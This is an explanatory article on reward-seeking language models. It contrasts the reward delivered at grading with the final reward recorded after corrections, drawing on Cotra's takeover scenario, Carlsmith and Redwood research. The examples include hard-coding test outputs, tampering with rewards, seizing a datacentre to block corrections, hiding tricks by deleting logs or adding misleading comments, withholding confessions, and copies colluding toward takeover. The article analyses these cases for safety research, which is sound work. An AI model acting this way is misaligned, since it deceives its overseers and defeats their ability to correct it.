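# AI systems that aim at the final recorded reward instead of the reward delivered at the time

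## How does a model in training get its reward?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. AI companies use this method in the later stages of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers who discover that a model got its score by cheating can later change the recorded reward and train the model on the corrected number. A model that understood this might aim at its final recorded reward, the score after any such corrections, instead of the score it gets when the task ends.

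The idea comes from *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, a July 2022 post by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Among other questions, she considered whether developers could stop a model from misbehaving by penalising any misbehaviour they found. She suspected that the penalties would teach the model to avoid only the misbehaviour people could find.

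### From attempt to update

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the computer picks one at random according to those probabilities. The rule that produces the probabilities is the model's policy. It is stored in the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model. In training, the developers set a task and let the model attempt it. An attempt at a coding task may take many turns, in which the model edits a file, runs the program, reads the error message and edits again. The developers score the whole attempt as a unit, called an episode.

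A grader then scores the model's output. The grader can be a person, a second model trained to predict people's judgements, or an ordinary computer program. The graders that OpenAI has offered its customers return a number between 0 and 1, with partial credit if the developer wants it. For code, the usual grader is a set of unit tests, small checks that run the program on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a very simple version that copies the model's code and the tests into a temporary folder, runs them, and returns 1.0 if everything passes within three seconds and 0.0 otherwise. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) examines a finer measure, the share of tests that pass, so a program that passes four of eight tests earns 0.5.

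The training system then stores the score with the transcript, the record of what the model read and wrote. In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025) trained small models to repair Python code, keeping the attempts and their rewards in a buffer and training from that. Training can follow grading very quickly, but it still happens afterward and uses the stored score.

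The last step is the update, a change to the weights. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that the company is now winding down, describes the whole cycle as "sample, grade, update" and the update itself as a nudge towards answers with higher scores. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

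where $x$ is a task from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to it, and $R$ is the reward. This is just the average reward over all tasks and all the responses the model might give. Nobody can compute that average for a real model, so the algorithm works from samples.

One common way to turn rewards into updates is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes briefly. The model makes several attempts at the same task. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the best attempt gets a normalised score of +1.4, the worst gets −1.4 and the middle two get zero. The update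 then makes every token of the best attempt a little more likely and every token of the worst a little less likely, while the middle two have no effect.

This procedure works even if the model never sees its reward or aims for it. The algorithm takes the reward as an input and strengthens whatever tendencies produced the high-scoring text. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a model can reliably act in ways that bring high reward without reasoning about the reward process, or even having an internal concept of reward. Whether training also produces models that reason about their reward and act on that reasoning is a separate question.

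### A program to repair

Rainone and colleagues gave their models tasks that each consisted of a description, some Python code that failed at least one unit test, and the tests themselves. A task counted as solved when the code passed all the tests. In one example, the code has to determine whether a number has an even or an odd number of divisors, and the prompt lists tests for 10, 100 and 125. A real repair makes the function count divisors correctly. But a two-line function that returns "Odd" for 100 and "Even" for everything else would also pass all three tests, even though it would be wrong for 9, which has three divisors.

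Suppose a longer program has several faults and the grader scores the share of tests passed. If the model makes an honest attempt and fixes some of the faults, half the tests pass and the score is 0.5. If it instead writes the expected outputs into the code without fixing anything, all the tests pass and the score is 1. If an engineer later reads that code and sees what happened, she changes the stored score to −2.

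| What the model does | Score at first | Score if someone finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs part of the program honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Makes the tests pass without a repair | 1 | −2 |

The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. The trick gets a higher reward than honest work as long as nobody notices it, and a much lower one once somebody does.

Writing the expected outputs into the code is a case of reward hacking, which is scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. It is possible because the reward only stands in for what the developers want. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls this a "proxy reward" and applies the term even to tasks with supposedly verifiable answers, since unit tests are "fundamentally limited". *TritonRL* (2025) explains that such tests often miss unusual inputs or leave out part of what the task requires. Models asked to write specialised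 code for graphics chips have exploited this by calling ready-made library functions instead. Training can make such tricks spread. If the attempt that scored 1 in the group of four was dishonest, and the two that scored 0.5 were honest partial repairs, the update makes cheating more likely and gives honest repair no push.

A model with enough access could go further and rewrite the test file so that every test passes, or break into the storage and overwrite the score. Interfering with the process that computes or stores the reward is called reward tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats it as a form of reward hacking and lists where it might happen: the human feedback, the observations the grader relies on, the grader's code, and the memory that holds the reward. More and better tests would expose a function that returns correct answers only for 10, 100 and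 125, but they would not help against a model that can edit the tests. To prevent that, developers have to secure the software and hardware.

An agent that tampers with its reward can also block future corrections. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to learn whether its job is to gather rocks or diamonds. The agent finds that it can get more reward by altering its own reward function and preventing anyone from correcting it.

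### What the model knows about its training

A model might write the expected outputs into its code without knowing that it is in training, because earlier updates favoured code like that. A model with situational awareness knows that it is in training and how its training and grading work. In the repair example, such a model knows that tests will score its code tonight, that an engineer may read the code next week, and that the score could then change.

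Cotra treats this kind of awareness as a matter of degree. Computer-controlled characters in video games have none. Dogs have some, since they seem to grasp that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. She places a student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay grades well above schoolchildren. She expects a very capable model to do better still, because it would have read a great deal about machine learning and might be building such systems itself. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides the range into five levels. At the third, a system understands its own training procedure and reward signals. At the fourth, it reasons about how its outputs will affect its future modification or deployment, which includes thinking about next week's engineer.

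Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge current models have. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the studies and finds the evidence more contested than for any other property it considers. Several experiments have found positive signs, but a model that recognises a well-known test may have memorised it, and a model that describes its own behaviour may be repeating a pattern from its training data. These are fair objections to claims about self-knowledge, but they have less force against the narrower claim that matters for reward, which is that a model acts differently depending on what it believes about its grader. Researchers can measure this without settling whether the model knows itself, and Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, found such sensitivity in training snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model.

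A model is playing the training game, in Cotra's phrase, when it uses this knowledge to get the best score, even where that departs from what the developers want. Reward hacking is not always playing the training game, because a model can hack its reward out of habit, without knowing what it is doing. A model that plays the training game also does not cheat all the time. If it thinks the engineer is sure to read the code, it may well submit an honest fix, and its work on that task will then look the same as that of a model that wanted to fix the program.

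Such a model could care about its score for different reasons. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. The second case is close to deceptive alignment. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) defines this as a model with its own objective understanding that it is in training and behaving as if it were aligned so that training will leave the objective alone. In the comments under her post, Cotra says that she is agnostic about the motive. She claims that training would favour one kind of behaviour, working out how to get the most reward, over a strategy such as always doing the nice thing.

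### Magma and Alex

To make that claim concrete, Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single powerful model, Alex, to do scientific research and engineering. Alex receives images of a computer screen as input and produces keystrokes as output. It first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, then to imitate what people do on their computers. It then goes through reinforcement learning on a very wide range of tasks, such as olympiad mathematics, games, software, factual questions and business advice. This training pushes Alex to maximise the sum of its rewards through the end of each episode, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

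She calls the method human feedback on diverse tasks. People look at what Alex did and the results, and reward what they judge desirable. They can also rely on an automatic measure where one exists, such as the score in a game. For software, the reward might depend on how fast the code runs, which bugs a compiler or reviewer catches, and whether reviewers like the style. The loop is the same as in the repair example, except that people do more of the first grading.

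Magma also wants Alex to be safe, and uses the same methods companies already use. When the researchers notice a bad behaviour, they change the training data or the rewards, train again, and check on new cases whether the behaviour has gone. Cotra expects this to work for any bad behaviour that people can understand and test for. Eventually Magma connects many copies of Alex to the internet and has them do research, while continuing to train the model on the results.

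Cotra argues that a takeover by AI systems is more likely than not if three simplifying assumptions all hold. The first, "racing forward", is that AI companies try to build the most powerful models they can and do not stop short of models that could collectively overpower humanity. The second is that human feedback on diverse tasks "scales far", meaning that bigger models and harder tasks are enough to produce systems that advance science on their own, with no change in the basic method. The third, "naive safety effort", is that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover by their own systems.

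Cotra's argument was conditional on three assumptions. She found the one about scaling plausible but adopted the other two only as a starting point for discussion. She wrote that the scenario "in this exact form is very unlikely to come to pass". She often pictured it happening in the late 2020s with little warning, but she mainly expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and training that continues for years with no clear line between laboratory and deployment. She thought her arguments would broadly apply in that world too. She was not confident that even the conditional claim was right, and in the comments she put her overall probability of "doom from AI" at something like 25%.

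She discusses the final recorded reward in an appendix to the post. She supposes that Magma has caught Alex doing something bad to raise its reward, such as lying to an evaluator or exploiting a security hole, and that the researchers then go back and change the rewards for those episodes to large negative numbers.

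## What is the difference between delivered and final recorded reward?

The reward for an episode can change after the episode is over. In a comment under her post, Cotra describes the simplest case. A model takes an action $a$ at time $t$, and its developers give it a reward $r_t$. Later, at time $t+k$, they realise that they should have given a different reward, $r_{t+k}$. They may have caught the model doing something nefarious, or they may know more by then about whether its plan was good. They change the reward for that action and run the training update again.

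The delivered reward, $r_t$, is the score an episode gets when a person or program first grades it. The final recorded reward is the score that stands after the last revision. With a single revision it is $r_{t+k}$, and if nobody changes the score, it equals the delivered reward. The revision window is the period in which the score can still be changed. For the program with the expected outputs written into it, the delivered reward was 1. If the engineer's correction is the last one, the final recorded reward is −2.

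The notation may confuse readers who know some reinforcement learning, where $r_{t+k}$ usually means a separate reward that arrives $k$ steps later. The agent then tries to maximize the sum of all its rewards. In Cotra's comment, both symbols refer to the same action, and the later number replaces the earlier one. The final recorded reward for the trick is therefore −2, not 1 − 2 = −1.

Suppose a model thinks there is a probability $p$ that the engineer will find the trick before the revision window closes. The expected final recorded reward for cheating is then

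$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-2) = 1 - 3p,$$

while an honest partial repair earns 0.5 either way. A model that aims at the delivered reward compares 1 with 0.5 and cheats, whatever $p$ is. A model that aims at the final recorded reward cheats only if $p$ is below one in six. When discovery is very unlikely, the two models do the same thing, and nobody could tell them apart by watching.

Revisions can also raise a score. Suppose one of the tests is wrong, and the model leaves it failing and explains why. The automatic grader takes off marks, but a reviewer later agrees with the model and restores them. Cotra notes that training on such corrections gives a model reason to accept a low reward now if a later increase is likely enough. She sees this as a benefit because a model that expects careful audits has less reason to manipulate the person it is dealing with.

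Cotra is less hopeful in her appendix on "training out" bad behaviour. In this scenario, Magma's researchers search Alex's past for episodes like the ones in which they caught it misbehaving, and penalise those too. She expects Alex to keep maximising reward, but to understand reward as the number left "after all rewrites and revisions are over".

Alex doesn't have to value that number for its own sake. In a footnote, Cotra imagines that Alex wants to discover all the secrets of the universe. Those discoveries are more likely in a future with more models like Alex, and a very high reward makes that future more likely. This version of Alex cares about the number only because of what the developers do with it. A model that valued the number itself would still care about it after the last training run had finished.

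### What "reward" might refer to

Even with the timing settled, Cotra finds "maximise reward" somewhat ambiguous. Alex might care about the number ultimately recorded for the episode in one of Magma's datacentres, about certain people ultimately entering a high number, or about people believing in the long run that it is doing a good job. She also allows for feedback other than numbers. The datacentre could store a video or written feedback from which a program calculates the reward, and the people could write something positive or look happy in front of a camera.

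These are usually the same. The engineer reads the code, stops believing that the model repaired the program, and types −2, which the database stores. They differ when one of those steps fails, and a later revision then means something different for each.

If Alex cares about the stored number, it makes no difference who changes it or why. A correction by the engineer counts, and so does a software fault that resets the score or an edit by Alex itself, provided the edit lasts. If an administrator restores the old value the next morning, Alex's edit does not affect the final record. This is why Cotra imagines Alex editing the data and then defending the datacentre against people who want to take it back and enter a very negative reward.

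If Alex cares about people entering a high number, its own edits to the database are worthless to it, and every revision is a new decision by a person. Alex then has to consider everyone who will ever have permission to change the score, including people who have not yet joined the company. It is also unclear who counts as entering a score. If Magma runs a script that lowers every score obtained with a known trick, a person wrote the script, but nobody made a decision about this particular episode.

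If Alex cares about what people believe, the stored score is only a sign of their opinion. An engineer might discover the trick and lose their good opinion of Alex but never change the score. Or Magma might halve every score when it adopts a new scale, without anyone thinking less of Alex. Beliefs also have no revision window. A company can lock its database after a month, but an engineer may still learn about the trick a year later, so a model that wants people's lasting good opinion has no date after which discovery stops mattering.

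Cotra lists these readings because she thinks a sufficiently powerful model would do best by seizing control under most of them. The range of readings also makes it harder to know what training has taught a model. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* covers a paper on a closely related ambiguity. A system in training may be unable to tell what the source of its reward is, and may pursue a more immediate source than the one its developers care about. Delivered and final recorded reward can be seen as two such candidates, separated by time. They are the same in any episode whose score nobody revises, so only revised episodes can teach a model the difference.

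### Whose reward, and when?

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong divides reward-seeking models by which episodes' reward they want. On-episode reward seekers want only the current episode's reward, which "reinforces their current action". Beyond-episode reward seekers have a wider notion of themselves and also want reward for other episodes, such as those of all copies that share their weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) treats the on-episode kind as the classic reward seeker and considers several closely related kinds.

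The difference would show up if several copies of an AI worked on different parts of one program and each copy received its own score. An on-episode reward seeker would put all its effort into its own part. A beyond-episode reward seeker might neglect its part to help the other copies, if that raised the total score.

This is easy to confuse with the difference between delivered and final recorded reward, since "beyond the episode" sounds like "later". But a model could care about a single episode and still want to know how its score looks in five years. The LessWrong post also mentions the opposite combination, a model that cares about the reward of other episodes but only over a short stretch of calendar time. Whose reward counts and when the model "reads" the score are separate questions, and the answers can combine in four ways:

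| Which rewards count | Score at delivery | Score after all revisions |
|---|---|---|
| This episode only | Cheats if tonight's tests will miss it | Cheats only if next week's engineer is also likely to miss it |
| Other episodes too | Gives up some of its own score so that other copies score higher tonight | Also hides other copies' tricks so that nobody marks them down later |

### How long is an episode?

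The table depends on knowing where an episode ends. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers call an episode and reward at the end, such as one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot. The incentivised episode is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise. Developers can choose the intuitive episode, but they have to find out how long the incentivised one is.

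Carlsmith gives the example of a training run that starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July. Its incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because no update in that run could respond to anything that happened after 1 July, and it could well be much shorter. This limit applies only to what training directly pressures the model to care about. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might still learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, if pursuing that goal earned enough reward within the ten minutes.

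Training doesn't necessarily teach a model to care about later episodes, even when its actions can affect them. Carlsmith considers a puzzle in which each day is an episode, and an agent either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives would earn far more over a month. Yet Krueger and colleagues (2020) found in an experiment that a basic policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of actions that earned high reward, learned to take the 1. Whatever yesterday's agent did, taking earns 1 more today than giving, so the updates reinforce taking rather than whatever earlier behaviour led to a lucky starting position. Carlsmith describes his own grasp of this argument as hazy, and he isn't sure that it holds for every training setup.

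The same experiment included Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. Some of these agents learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored reward from future episodes. Carlsmith's explanation is that an agent that gives often also receives 10 on more days, which raises the average reward it gets when it gives. Developers who treated each day as an episode would have been wrong to assume that the agent would optimize only for that day's reward.

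Regular revision can lengthen the incentivised episode more directly. In the repair example, the intuitive episode ends tonight, when the tests run. If the developers train on the engineer's −2, they penalise the model because a person looked at its work and understood it a week after it finished, which pushes the model to care about what happens next week.

Carlsmith's definition requires the consequence to happen first and the update to respond to it. Suppose a grader predicts that the code will fail for a customer next month and gives it a low score now. The update could be the same as if the developers had waited for the failure. Carlsmith still chooses not to count such predictions as lengthening the incentivised episode, but he warns that they are one way short episodes could produce a model with long-term aims.

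Revising the reward doesn't lengthen the incentivised episode unless developers train on the revised number. If they audit only one episode in a thousand, nearly all the updates still follow the delivered reward. Cotra expected revision to be routine. In reply to Peter McCluskey, a commenter who had expected Alex to be rather short-sighted, she suggested that even with episodes of about an hour, developers would reward Alex immediately with their best guess and keep editing the score as more information came in. McCluskey asked whether this would make Alex care about outcomes months ahead, which seemed to him "somewhat close to what it would take to be a major danger".

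The incentivised episode still can't extend past the end of training. In Carlsmith's six-month run, a correction made in August, after training has ended, puts no pressure on the model because there are no more updates. If the database stays open until December, the final recorded reward therefore lies beyond the incentivised episode. A model might still care about it, having learned from earlier corrections that the last recorded number is the one that counts. Its goal would then extend beyond the period that training incentivised, like wanting gold coins over all time.

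In most cases, revising rewards later would lengthen the incentivised episode without widening it to include the rewards of other copies of the model. If a reviewer revises Monday's score on Friday, Monday's agent has a reason to care about that score until Friday. It has no reason to care about Tuesday's score unless the reviewer also credits it for helping Tuesday's agent. Some reviewers might do this, for example by rewarding a model for leaving clear notes for the next one.

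A reader's comment under Carlsmith's text defines an episode as everything on a causal path from an action to its reward, plus whatever falls in between. If "reward" means the delivered reward, the engineer's audit is outside the episode, because that score existed before she opened the file. The episode includes both the audit and the week of waiting if "reward" means the final recorded reward. An "on-episode" model may therefore care about a very long stretch of time.

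### Why scope matters for safety

The LessWrong post describes beyond-episode reward seekers as significantly more dangerous and calls them "essentially schemers". In *Fitness-Seekers*, schemers are models that want something they would gain from influence in deployment. Beyond-episode reward seekers care about the reward of many copies, so the post predicts that those copies will cooperate, including in an attempt to take over. They may also evade detection, and satisfying them might require more than people are willing to give up.

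On-episode reward seekers lack these shared ambitions. To take over, they would have to succeed within one episode or somehow arrange cooperation between copies that each want only their own reward. They also do not care whether the developers deploy them, so they have no reason to hide their motives to protect a future deployment. According to the post, developers could probably notice them in "honest tests", which do not rely on deceiving the model. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly describes models that focus on doing well in training and evaluations as "notably safer" in many ways than classic schemers, though still a cause for substantial concern.

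The LessWrong post gives reasons to expect either kind. Texts on the internet usually describe an AI system as a single thing with a name, so a model may start reinforcement learning thinking of all its copies as "itself". But training can penalise that attitude when episodes interact. For example, some developers have tried training models to confess, in a separate episode, to any tricks they used in the main one. A beyond-episode reward seeker might deny using a trick so that the developers don't block it for other copies, and it would then score badly on the confession.

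Such penalties could turn it into an on-episode reward seeker. They could also teach it to give up some of the reward it wants in the short run to keep training from changing its goal. The two motivations are so similar that, according to the post, either could drift into the other fairly easily.

The post tentatively gives a near-future reward seeker a 55% chance of being on-episode, a 25% chance of being beyond-episode and guarding its goals, and a 20% chance of being beyond-episode and not guarding them. These numbers don't measure how likely a model is to seek reward at all. The post leans towards the on-episode kind for four main reasons. Near-future models will probably not be very good at guarding their goals, their idea of who they are is probably easy to change, and at least some training episodes will probably interact. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, also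 occasionally seems to identify with the single running copy, for example by expressing concern about the end of a conversation.

### On-episode reward seekers that wait for the final score

The post's definition of an on-episode reward seeker doesn't specify when the model reads its score. If developers train on the engineer's −2, that number affects the same behaviour as the original 1 did, so a model that wants a high corrected score still wants the reward that reinforces its current action. Such a model could be an on-episode reward seeker and yet have no fixed point at which it stops caring about the result. This is an inference from the definition, not a claim in the post, but it matters because the post's reassurances fit a model that loses interest once it has its reward.

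Whether an on-episode reward seeker has ambitions beyond the episode depends on which reward it wants. A model that wants the delivered reward has nothing left to gain once a grader has delivered its score, but a model that wants a high final score still cares about who will control the database next year. In a comment under Cotra's post, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that a model trained on edited rewards might worry about a takeover by other AI systems that it had not helped, because the winners could punish it by lowering its past rewards. In his view, retroactive editing therefore "breaks myopia as a safety property". Myopia here means indifference to anything after a short horizon, and some researchers have hoped that it would keep models on short tasks from plotting.

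Shulman's point gives a model a reason to help with a takeover, but little opportunity to do so. The copy that repaired the program usually stops running when the task ends, so it would have to rely on other copies, and if those are on-episode reward seekers too, they don't care about its score. Beyond-episode reward seekers share an aim, whereas these models would have to make a deal and trust one another to keep it. If all their scores sit in one database, though, whoever controls it could easily keep a promise to give every copy a high score. Cooperation between copies still looks harder for on-episode reward seekers than for beyond-episode ones, but less hard than it would be if each copy cared only about the score at delivery.

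The claim about hiding is partly right. A model that cares only about this episode's final recorded reward gains nothing from staying deployed, since withdrawing it wouldn't lower that reward and might even mean fewer audits. So it has no reason to pose as a trustworthy model just to stay in use. But it has a strong reason to hide what it did in this episode. It has to fool everyone who might read the code while the reward can still change, whereas a model that wants the delivered reward has to fool only the grader and could admit everything the next day. To protect its final reward, a model might add comments that make the hard-coded outputs look like a reasonable shortcut, or delete the log that shows how it produced them.

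The difference also matters when developers truthfully tell a model that they will give it a high score if it admits to a trick. A model that aims at the delivered reward should take the offer. For a model that aims at the final recorded reward, the choice depends on whether it expects the high score to stand when somebody rereads the confession a year later. If it doubts this, it may keep quiet, and the developers may wrongly conclude that there was nothing to admit.

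The difference also matters when developers try to win a model's cooperation by rewarding it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that if an AI just wanted a grader to give its behaviour a high score, developers could easily satisfy it, without even changing the weights of the deployed model. It adds that this probably wouldn't work indefinitely, since AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control. The approach runs into trouble earlier with a model that wants the final recorded reward, because a high score today satisfies the model only to the extent that it trusts developers never to lower the score. Developers could lock the entry at almost no financial cost, but then they couldn't correct the score if they found out that the model had cheated. And if the model thought that someone might one day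 unlock the entry, it would still have some reason to want control of the database.

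## When does a later change to the record affect the model?

A later change to the recorded reward affects the model's weights only if a training update uses the new value. Everything the model has learned is in those weights. If the engineer who finds the hard-coded outputs replaces the stored 1 with −2 and does nothing else, the model is just as likely to hard-code outputs as it was before. A model that already values the stored number might care about her edit, but it must have learned to value that number in earlier training.

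An edited record can still affect a model indirectly. If the company trains its grader on the log, the edit changes the scores of future episodes. If the company keeps the snapshot of the model with the best corrected record, the edit helps determine which snapshot that is. Carlsmith calls this kind of selection an outer loop. In his example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and the developers keep the one that does best in the last game. He thinks such loops may exert much weaker pressure than the updates themselves, and the arithmetic below leaves them out.

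### Three ways to apply a correction

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the basic formula behind many of these updates. For a single episode, it amounts to

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, g, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is the model's response and $\eta$ is a small step size. The vector $g$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make this response more likely. The reward $R$ sets how far they move, and a negative reward reverses the direction. As long as $g$ stays the same, repeated updates on one response add up, so the total push on the policy is the sum of the rewards used.

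Suppose the training system has already made an update on the trick with its delivered reward of 1. What the engineer's −2 then does depends on how the company applies it:

- If she only edits the log, the total push stays at 1 and training has encouraged the trick.
- If the system makes a second update with a reward of −2, the total is 1 − 2 = −1. Training now discourages the trick, but only half as strongly as the new score suggests.
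- If the system replaces the original update, or applies a correction that exactly cancels it, the total is −2. The size of that correction is −3, the difference between the new score and the old one.

Cotra's comment about changing the reward and re-running the update could describe either of the last two. In another reply under *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she wrote that a later negative update has "functionally the same effect" as changing the reward. She is right about the direction, since both −1 and −2 discourage the trick, but the size also matters when the trick might not be discovered.

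Let $p$ be the probability that the engineer finds the trick. The first update happens either way, so the expected push is $1 - 2p$ with a second update of −2 and $1 - 3p$ with an exact correction. An honest partial repair gets a push of 0.5, assuming nobody revises its score.

| What happens after discovery | Total push if she finds the trick | Expected push | When training favours the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
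| Only the log changes | 1 | $1$ | Always |
| The system adds an update of −2 | −1 | $1 - 2p$ | When $p$ is below 1/4 |
| The system replaces or exactly corrects the update | −2 | $1 - 3p$ | When $p$ is below 1/6 |

A model that aims at its final recorded reward also stops cheating once the engineer finds one trick in six. So training rewards that aim accurately only if the correction is exact. Suppose the engineer finds one trick in five. Under exact correction, the average update for the trick is 0.4, and training favors honest work. If the system instead leaves the original update in place and adds one of −2, the average is 0.6 and training favors the trick, even though its average final recorded reward is still 0.4.

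Jain describes a similar threshold in the training of Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is therefore positive only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The developers didn't give the model that probability, and Jain presumes that it learned an internal estimate. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The rewards were first scores rather than revisions, but the results suggest that a reward that depends on what a person does next can teach a model to act as if it were predicting that person.

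### Several revisions in a row

The same reasoning covers any number of revisions. Let $R_0$ be the delivered reward and $R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n$ the scores that successively replace it. If each revision triggers an update equal to the change in the score, the pushes add up to

$$R_0 + (R_1 - R_0) + (R_2 - R_1) + \dots + (R_n - R_{n-1}) = R_n.$$

Every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final recorded reward remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

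Suppose the engineer enters −2, and a reviewer later decides that the task was badly worded and reduces the penalty to −1. The corrections are −3 and +1, so the total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which matches the final score. If the system instead makes a fresh update with each new score, the total is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so the model is pushed harder against the trick even though the reviewer raised the score.

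### What the sum ignores

The calculation uses the raw reward as the push. Most algorithms first subtract a baseline, such as the batch's average reward (used in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*), so that only better-than-average attempts are reinforced. Suppose the average is 0.5 in every batch. An exact correction is still −3, because the baseline cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so its threshold stays at one in six. But a fresh update with the score of −2 now gives a push of −2.5, which moves its threshold from one in four to one in five.

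Group relative policy optimisation complicates this further, because each attempt's push depends on the scores of the whole group. If the best attempt in the earlier group of four was the trick and its score falls to −2, every push changes:

| Attempt | First score | First push | Corrected score | Push with corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes nothing | 0 | −1.4 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Honest partial repair (two attempts) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.7 |
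| The trick | 1 | +1.4 | −2 | −1.7 |

An exact correction would have to revisit all four attempts. Penalising only the trick would not give the two honest repairs the reinforcement they would have received if the grader had detected the trick at once.

The sum also assumes that $g$ stays the same, but it changes whenever the policy does. Take a toy model with one adjustable number, the log-odds of choosing the trick over an honest repair. The slope of the trick's log-probability is then one minus its probability. If that probability is 0.2 at first, the slope is 0.8, and a reward of 1 gives a push of +0.8. Suppose that by the time the engineer reads the code, further training has raised the probability to 0.9. The slope is now 0.1, so her correction of −3 gives a push of −0.3. The two pushes still total +0.5 in favor of the trick, even though the correction was supposed to be exact.

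Importance weights can adjust for some of this. They multiply each old episode's contribution by the episode's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. In the toy example the weight is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the correction becomes −1.35 and the total is −0.55. If the model had almost stopped using the trick by then, the weight would be close to zero and an old penalty would have little effect. For long transcripts the weight is a product of one ratio per token, so it can become huge or tiny. *ExGRPO* (2025) notes that several methods for reusing old episodes leave out importance weighting.

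To replace the score exactly, developers would have to restore the weights from before the first update, change the score and repeat all the training since. Even then, the model would make different attempts the second time. If they instead add a correction to a model that has since been trained further, the result falls between the simple cases in the table, or occasionally outside them.

### Most training uses an episode briefly

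Any correction depends partly on whether the training system still has the episode. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes current reinforcement learning for language models as "overwhelmingly on-policy", meaning that the model is trained on attempts by its current version. The system samples fresh attempts, uses them for a few updates and discards them. This is practical because a language model can produce another attempt by running again, whereas a robot has to physically move.

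There is also a mathematical reason. Jain points out that the update formula is valid only if the responses come from the policy being updated, and after one update the existing responses come from its predecessor. In practice, some systems relax this requirement a little. SemiAnalysis' *RL Systems Mind the Gap* describes systems that save time by sending new weights to the model while some attempts are still in progress, so one attempt can come from more than one version. The resulting delay is still much shorter than the week between the repair and the engineer's audit.

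In the standard methods that *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) reviews, the grader assigns rewards based only on the current samples, not earlier attempts. A company may keep old transcripts for other reasons, but to train on a revised score, it would have to deliberately bring a finished episode back into training.

### Replaying and relabelling old episodes

Some methods keep old episodes and train on them again, a practice called experience replay. *RLEP* (2025) first collects attempts that reached a verified correct answer. At each later training step, it adds some of these to the fresh attempts and computes the update from the combined set. The aim is to learn more from successes that were hard to find.

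Replay makes a wrong score more harmful because the system can reinforce the same trick each time it draws that episode from the pool. If the trick passes as a verified success with a score of 1, three updates add up to 3 in its favor, ignoring baselines. A single update at the corrected score of −2 reduces the total to 1, so training has still encouraged the trick. To prevent this, the engineer would need to catch the trick earlier, replay the corrected episode more often or apply a larger correction.

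Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* that old episodes can also destabilise training, because a language model's policy changes quickly with each update. They therefore delete any episode older than a set number of training steps, and replay most often those whose scores were far above or below the rest of their group. With models of three sizes, this method beat both ordinary training and simpler replay on five mathematics benchmarks. Under this method, an episode in which the model used a trick would be a good candidate for replay if someone quickly rescored it to −2, since that is far below the other scores. If the audit came after the age limit, the episode would already have been deleted.

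Most replay methods reuse stored episodes without changing their scores. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) also changed the scores while training simulated robots to walk and handle objects. A teacher watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. These choices were used to train a reward model, a program that predicts which behaviour the teacher would prefer, and the robots trained on its scores. Each round of new answers changed the reward model, so the older episodes' scores became out of date. Earlier researchers had avoided this problem by using on-policy methods. Lee and colleagues instead rescored every stored episode each time the reward model changed.

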